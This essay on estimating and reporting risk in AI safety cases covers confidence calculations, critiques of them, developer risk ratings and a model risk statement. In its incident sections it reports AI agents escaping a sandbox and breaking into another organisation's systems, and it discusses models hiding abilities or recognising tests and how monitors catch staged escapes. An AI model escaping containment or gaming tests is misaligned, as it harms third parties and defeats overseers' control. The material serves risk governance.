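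Aircraft makers combine prior confidence with testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are already 95% sure a system has no critical faults, a run of failure-free hours makes it likely that the system will go about ten times as long without a critical failure. Experience from the first few aircraft then supports flying more. AI developers can also release systems gradually, but they would struggle to justify 95% confidence that a language model has no critical faults to begin with.

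### When the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a similar point about very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A scientist may calculate that an experiment has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, but that figure applies only if her theory, model and arithmetic are sound. The overall risk is

P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument flawed) × risk if flawed

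Suppose a safety case calculates a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, but there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1% risk of disaster. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly a hundred times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would barely change the total. If independent reviewers cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 1 in 90,000.

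The formula needs an estimate of the risk when the argument gives no reassurance, which could come from a base rate or a separate panel. Suppose the cyber developer's argument, if sound, implies a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack, and experts who ignore the argument estimate 5%. With 17% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is 0.17 × 0.1% + 0.83 × 5%, or about 4.2%. At such low confidence, the safety case lowers the experts' estimate only slightly, which may be the most useful thing for a board to know.

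Any estimate of the chance that a safety case's argument is flawed is itself a rough judgment. A developer could look at how often outside reviewers have found serious errors in similar safety cases, but AI safety cases are too new to have much of a record. The developer can also reduce the harm that would follow if the argument were wrong, for example by keeping the ability to shut the system down.

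### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They changed the inputs in the inventors' own examples and found that each method could give implausible results. In one example, the argument that a system was safe depended on having a complete list of hazards. When they cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

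Methods that average confidence across claims can hide a weak claim. If one claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the average is 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% even though nothing about the system has changed.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help justify putting a critical system into service.

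Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject most of these examples before any calculation, since no reviewer would accept a claim as true with only 0.01% confidence in it. They call the splitting example contrived because, if a test campaign were split into ten pieces, each piece would justify less confidence than the whole campaign.

Their reply deals with the absurd cases better than with the moderate ones. In one of their examples, they divide a system's risk into hazard 1 alone (60%), hazard 2 alone (30%) and everything else (10%). They are 90%, 95% and 80% confident, respectively, that these parts are under control, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. This is a reasonable measure of how much of the risk the argument covers. But the probability that all three parts are under control can't exceed 80%, and a board might easily mistake the 90.5% for that probability.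 Their new method still lacks the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

People who work with safety cases share these doubts. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. The practitioner with the positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful inputs.

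One alternative is to count how many doubts about the safety case, called defeaters, have been resolved. A developer who has identified eight defeaters and resolved six would report "6 out of 8", which Diemert and colleagues warn readers not to interpret as a probability. The count is easy to check, but it gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight, so a developer can improve it by listing and resolving more trivial ones.

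A better reason to do the calculations is that they show where an argument is weak, even if nobody trusts the total. In the cyber example, suppose the developer disproves the worry that attacks can go undetected for weeks, raising confidence in the monitoring evidence from 0.6 to 0.85. The product then rises from 0.17 to 0.25. Disproving the worry that managers would ignore the shutdown procedure would raise the 0.8 to 0.9, and the product only to 0.20. The developer therefore has a reason to work on monitoring first, and this ranking would hold even with quite large errors in the inputs. The lower bound stays at 0 in both cases, so it doesn't help the developer choose between them.

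Barrett and colleagues turn this into a score for deciding which doubt to investigate first:

priority = (probability that the doubt holds + gain in confidence from disproving it) / effort

With the illustrative values, the monitoring doubt scores 1.38 and the shutdown doubt scores 0.85. The gains are only 0.08 and 0.03, so the scores depend almost entirely on probability and effort. A team that wants the gain to matter would have to give it extra weight.

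### Which claims experts can help with

Some leaf claims need no expert elicitation. If a claim states only that the model scored below a certain level on a test, the test record is enough to check it. Experts may still be useful for the next step, which is to infer from the score what criminals could do with the model.

Expert elicitation suits claims about how people and organisations will behave, such as whether managers would take a profitable system offline within a day. Experts can start from how often companies have withdrawn products that quickly, and the organiser can test the experts' accuracy by asking them to predict the result of an unannounced drill. The experts would probably still disagree, but the board would have a range of estimates and the reasons for them instead of an invented probability of 0.8.

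Experts can do much less to support claims that nothing is missing. They can add to a list of hazards, but running out of ideas doesn't show that the list is complete. Barrett and colleagues found that this problem recurred in the cyber example. The developer relies on monitoring because it can't foresee new kinds of attack, but it also can't estimate how well monitoring would detect an attack nobody has imagined. They suggest putting more effort into resilience, to limit the damage if detection fails.

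Whether a model hides its abilities is also a poor question for an expert panel. Experts can give a probability, as the simulated ones did with their 19%, but an organiser would struggle to find seed questions similar enough to test their judgement. Experiments in which one team trains a model to hide an ability and another team tries to find it would give the experts evidence for their estimates.

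Sometimes the developer should change the claim before asking experts about it. One step in the cyber example is that a new AI-enabled attack won't cause more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of detection, because no new type of attack ever has. Asking experts how confident they are in that step would produce another number like 0.8. The developer could instead ask them for the probability that such an attack causes more than $1 billion of damage in that time. They could start from the record of past attacks, estimate how much AI changes the risk, and give the board a probability of harm to compare with a limit.

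## Writing and judging an AI developer's risk statement

In their statements from the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described the danger from their models in words rather than as a probability that a board could compare with a limit. But both companies offer evidence, and some of OpenAI's newer commitments are precise enough for outsiders to check.

### "Very low", "low" and "cannot rule out"

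Anthropic rated the alignment risk from its models (the risk that they act on goals nobody intended) as "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. Readers could tell that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, which a company gains little by admitting, but they couldn't tell by how much. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 0.1% to 3% would both fit those words, though a director might reasonably ignore the first and stop a release over the second.

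Also in September, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate covers all AI over ten years, while the "low" rating covers Anthropic's own models, so both could be right. But someone who sees only "low" and "more than 10%" could easily think one of them must be wrong.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capability. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented new routes. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, was Critical in cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold.

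This statement combines two uncertainties, that Astra *may* have an ability and that the ability *could* lead to severe harm. A reader who takes "may" to mean 50% and "could" to mean 10% would estimate a 5% chance of severe harm, while one who takes them to mean 90% and 50% would estimate 45%.

"Cannot rule out" can still be a sensible trigger for precautions. Suppose stricter controls cost $20 million, and running a Critical model without them would cause an average of $1 billion in harm. The controls are worth having if the chance that the model is Critical is above 2%. OpenAI did act on the possibility by extending its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, which requires roughly 20% more computing for the monitored activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A board would still want to know how low the probability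 must be for OpenAI to treat the risk as ruled out, because that threshold determines when the precautions end.

### Putting the questions to both companies

A board would need to check the documents behind these statements against the questions for recipients of a success figure. "Alignment risk" is a kind of danger, so Anthropic's rating needs to refer to a specific event that someone could later observe. OpenAI's event is clearer because the company can test Astra and decide whether it is Critical, but that decision is about what the model can do. The board also needs the probability of harm over a stated period, which neither Anthropic's "low" nor OpenAI's "may meet" provides.

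Risk depends heavily on conditions. A model might be low-risk while only employees use it and the monitors work, but much riskier if thieves copy it. AI companies now have incidents of their own from which to estimate a base rate. A board should ask how many incidents there were, out of how many tests, and how many the company found only by luck.

If the board sees only a one-word rating, it can't know what argument the rating rests on or how that argument might fail. Barrett and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system lacks the ability to cause harm, that it has the ability but other controls stop it, and that its developer can trust it not to cause harm. The first can fail if a new model gains the missing ability, the second if an agent gets around the controls, and the third if a model that behaves well in tests behaves differently outside them.

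Each rating also comes from the company as a whole, so the board should ask who wrote it, whether anyone inside disagreed, and what that person would have written. Neither company worded its rating in a way that anyone could score.

### What the documents do supply

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out the beginnings of a safety case. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

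Several of the guidelines would produce evidence that could be used to estimate risk. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof records of what agents do, attacks on the company's own test environments, and checks on whether models recognise that they are being tested, with levels at which training must stop. These checks would help readers judge how far to trust a clean test record.

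The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a model or its use inside the company. This makes them narrower than the safety cases for deployment that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes.

OpenAI went further on 18 November. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. An internal advisory group may review OpenAI's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open how often this review and oversight take place, so a regulator should ask how many times each has happened.

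The company has also published unfavourable evidence about itself. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI used to attack its own safeguards found ways out of the isolated machines meant to contain them, and that OpenAI disclosed and fixed the flaws. OpenAI's *Research and releases*, an index of its safety work, lists a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports, and a set of priorities for outside assessors. The six reports are a start on estimating a base rate, but they provide only the numerator.

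Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments don't say how much risk is too much. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, commits the company to explaining how it has reduced risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI has since promised to slow down or stop when going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". Any of these commitments could adopt Barrett and colleagues' template, in which a risk is unacceptable if there is more than an X% chance of losing over $Y billion or more than Z lives. Choosing X, Y and Z is a value judgment that a board can make without knowing the actual risk.

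### The 2026 incidents as a test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, a model in training briefly reached the live internet. Engadget describes the July incident as the first in a series of reports of AI misbehaviour from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

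It is hard to say whether the July incident proved an earlier statement wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of severe harm, and its rule for High models covers safeguards before deployment, but these agents were still being tested. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could fit a 1% or a 20% chance of an escape. In the 2025 update, OpenAI listed "undermining safeguards" among the abilities it was still researching, for which it had yet to develop threat models and advanced tests, but it did not say how likely this danger was.

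OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related problem in ordinary use, where employees using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned and then restored limited access. This is evidence that a clean result on the old tests had meant less about the model's risk than it seemed to.

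The incidents should raise estimates of the chance that containment fails, but they don't refute a rating of "low" for catastrophic harm, since neither caused a catastrophe. Suppose a director had thought it 80% likely that a company's containment was strong, with a 5% chance of an escape in six months, and 20% likely that it was weak, with a 50% chance. Her overall estimate of the chance of an escape was 14%. After one escape, the chance that containment is weak rises to 71%, and her estimate for the next six months, if nothing changes, rises to 37%. OpenAI did change its approach. It concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

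Its newer commitments are also much easier to score than its older ones:

| Commitment | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (2025) | Nothing, until OpenAI gives a level |
| Slow or stop at "an unacceptable safety risk" | Nothing, until OpenAI gives a level |
| Raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing (August 2026) | A log of alert times |
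| Pause the activity if nobody can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (August 2026) | A log of alerts and pauses |
| Stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command (November 2026) | Drills |

The 35-second figure comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. It is the time the system takes to stop after someone gives the command, and doesn't include the time a person takes to decide.

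The alert target had its first public test in September. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was well within the target, although containment had failed. OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face's systems.

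One success in real use is very little evidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only failure rates above 95%. The replay is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after that incident and knew what the monitors had to find. Detection times are also a biased sample, since they leave out escapes that nobody detected.

Staged escapes would avoid this problem. If a separate team attempts 60 of them without warning the people who watch the monitors, and the monitors catch every one in time, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the monitors miss fewer than about 5% of escapes of that kind. A real escape might be of another kind, so the team should keep inventing new kinds.

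### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes with a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for developers of the most advanced models to do risk modelling (tracing how a model could lead to harm) and risk estimation. These developers must use "state of the art" methods, but the Code doesn't define the term, and there is no consensus on which methods qualify. Under California's law SB 53, developers are also expected to assess catastrophic risks and can largely choose their own method.

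So neither sets out a method that would require a developer to publish a percentage, and a company can presumably meet its duty by arguing well that its risk is "low". A regulator comparing two companies then has to compare words instead of numbers. The regulator could ask for more without changing the law by treating a risk estimate that states the event, the period and a probability range as part of the state of the art.

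Another difficulty is that the July agents were still at the research stage, which OpenAI treats as separate from internal use and prior to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both sets of rules, doesn't mention that stage when it describes its scope. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally, where the risk is that they get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements, but a company can change its own policy more easily than it can change a law.

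The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also wrote, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), that rapid progress had outpaced several risk management practices, with dangers now appearing during development. AISI wants to help developers agree on good practice that could later become formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements. A standard form for risk statements would fit that programme well.

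### A model statement

The statement below is for an imaginary developer, and all its figures are invented. It covers both a fairly likely event whose outcome will soon be known and the rare event the board cares about most.

| Item | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Event A | An AI agent that we are training, testing or using internally gets into another organisation's computer system without permission. An outside auditor decides. |
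| Event B | Event A happens and causes over $100 million of damage. |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Conditions | Training stays off the live internet. No model more capable than our current best goes into internal use. |
| Estimate for A | 26% (panel: 10%, 15%, 25%, 30%, 50%) |
| Estimate for B | 1.2% (panel: 0.05%, 0.15%, 0.5%, 1.05%, 4%) |
| Limit for B | 1%, set by the board before it saw the estimate |
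| Base rate | Three A events in the past 12 months, which implies a 78% chance in six months if nothing had changed. None of 23 known cases at any company caused damage on the scale of B. |
| Main reasons | Training no longer has internet access. Monitors caught 57 of 60 staged escapes. |
| Strongest doubt | The agents may have recognised the staged escapes as tests. |
| Dissent | The expert who gave 50% and 4% thinks this doubt is probably right. |
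| Early indicator | In March we stage 100 new escapes. If the monitors miss more than five (20% likely), the estimate for A rises to 50%. Otherwise it falls to 20%. |
| Author and record | Our head of risk assessment, who has no vote on releases. Brier score of 0.15 on 12 earlier forecasts, against 0.19 for the base rate. |
| Next review | 31 March, or at once if a condition fails |

A reader can check that these numbers agree. Three incidents a year is 1.5 per half-year, which gives a 78% chance of at least one in six months. The estimate of 26% corresponds to 0.3 incidents per half-year, so the panel believes that the new safeguards have cut the incident rate by about four-fifths. A director who finds that too optimistic can use her own figure instead. If she thinks the safeguards only halved the rate, the chance is 53%.

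For event B, the author multiplied each expert's probability of a break-in by the same expert's probability that a break-in would do that much damage. The five products average 1.15%, which is above the board's limit. Averaging each set of estimates first would have given 26% times 3%, or 0.8%, which is below the limit. That figure is too low because the expert who thinks break-ins are likely also thinks they would do more damage.

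Without that one expert, the average would be 0.4%. The board should therefore keep her on the panel and find out whether she is right about the staged escapes, perhaps by paying for a better test.

### Logging and scoring the statement

The company should store each statement where nobody can edit it, as OpenAI recommends for records of what its agents do. Each revision should be a new entry that gives the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change. If Anthropic had reported its move from "very low" to "low" this way, readers would know how large the change was.

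When the period ends, the auditor decides whether each event happened. The panel's 26% estimate for event A gets a Brier score of 0.07 if the event didn't happen and 0.55 if it did. A half-year without a break-in would favour the panel's 26% over the unchanged base rate of 78% by only about three to one, so the board shouldn't conclude much from one such result.

Building a record from two statements a year would take far too long. The author can add smaller questions every month, such as how many alerts will take longer than 30 minutes or how many staged escapes will succeed. Ten a month makes 120 a year, enough for a rough check of his calibration. The score is almost useless for rare events such as event B, and the best available check is on the steps that lead to them.

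The log also needs a rule for pauses. According to IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. If a pause voided the forecast, the log would omit the periods when something had gone wrong. It is better for the forecast to account for whatever the company might decide to do, including pausing, and for the log to note any pause beside the outcome.

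### Showing it to executives

Barrett and colleagues recommend pictures over text for executives and regulators, many of whom have no technical training. They mainly propose a diagram that rates a safety case on the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. The calculated confidence is low in their example, which they think is realistic for a case about cyberattacks. They expect an executive who sees the low rating to start asking questions, which seems a good reason to include it.

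They count scientific agreement as high only when people with different incentives, such as regulators, have thoroughly reviewed the case, so agreement among five employees wouldn't qualify. The model statement would also rate poorly on agreement, because its estimates for event B differ by a factor of 80.

They suggest presenting the risk itself as a curve that shows how likely each size of loss is. Unlike the phrase "a 10% chance of harm", a curve distinguishes a 10% chance of losing $1 million from a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. Their own analysis could not produce such a curve, but a simulation like SaferAI's can.

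Wording also affects the decision. Patients accept a drug more readily when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do, so Barrett and colleagues advise stating the chance that the harm happens. For event A, that means leading with 26%. The statement can also give the 74% chance that A doesn't happen, which makes it harder to dismiss as alarmist.

The evaluator can include a short statement with the diagram. In the version that Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby, she declares that she understands the system and what is at stake, has actively looked for doubts, and has identified what evidence would prove the case wrong. The statement makes her answerable for the judgment, when otherwise nobody would be. Barrett and colleagues would also test any diagram in a randomised trial with the people who will use it, and keep its designers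 out of the feedback sessions.

### Objections to publishing numbers

A company that knows its limit is 1% has an incentive to arrive at 0.9%. The model statement shows how easily it could do so, by averaging in the wrong order or leaving out one expert. But choosing "very low" over "low" is even easier, and nobody can detect it afterwards. If the company publishes its calculation, a critic can at least find the step where the figure dropped below the limit. The choice of panel is harder to check, so an outsider should still make it.

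Companies also fear lawsuits and unfavourable comparisons with rivals. After an accident, a lawyer could quote the 1.2% as proof that the developer knew about the danger, and a developer that publishes 1.2% looks worse than a rival that says "low". Requiring every developer to report on the same event would fix the comparison problem, but the legal fear is harder to address. A company that writes "low" while its staff privately say 1% may be no better off in court, but its lawyers will probably still prefer "low". Jackson and colleagues favour disclosure in tiers. A regulator might see the full estimate straight away and the public a summary, with the figures published once the forecast period is over so that anyone can score them.

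The worry about false authority is stronger for AI than for most subjects. Barrett and colleagues don't trust calculated confidence as an absolute value either. They think the most realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of how thoroughly the developer has dealt with them. A model statement can help with this, because people who must agree on a number soon discover where their assumptions differ. Where a single figure would be too precise, a developer could give a band such as "0.1% to 1%", which events can still count against. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others that gives each risk a band and documents the assumptions behind it.

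The last objection is that strong safety cases won't be ready in time. Sceptics argue that a convincing case for a very powerful system would have to show that its developer can protect it from the most capable governments' hackers and that it has no hidden aims. Suppose good evidence has reduced the probability of hidden aims to 3%, and the target is 0.25%. The developer then needs further evidence that is about 12 times more likely if the system has no hidden aims than if it has them. No known test comes close to providing that for a system capable of recognising tests. Some optimists reply that developers could use a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. But if each of ten such steps is 99% reliable, the whole chain is only about 90% reliable.

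Sceptics add that a company that can't make its case will carry on anyway, since a pause of several years would leave it unable to compete. The pauses in 2026 are weak evidence on this point because they show only that OpenAI will accept short delays. It stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer and then for 11 days after the September incident.

Some of the sceptics would rather have companies publish reports on risk, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to stop looking for reasons why it isn't. The model statement is closer to such a report than to a safety case. Its author doesn't have to prove anything, and can write 30% if the evidence is too poor to support the 1% they hoped for. A board that sees 30% can still decide to go ahead, but it can't later claim that it wasn't told. A company could fill in the form next month for models it already has.
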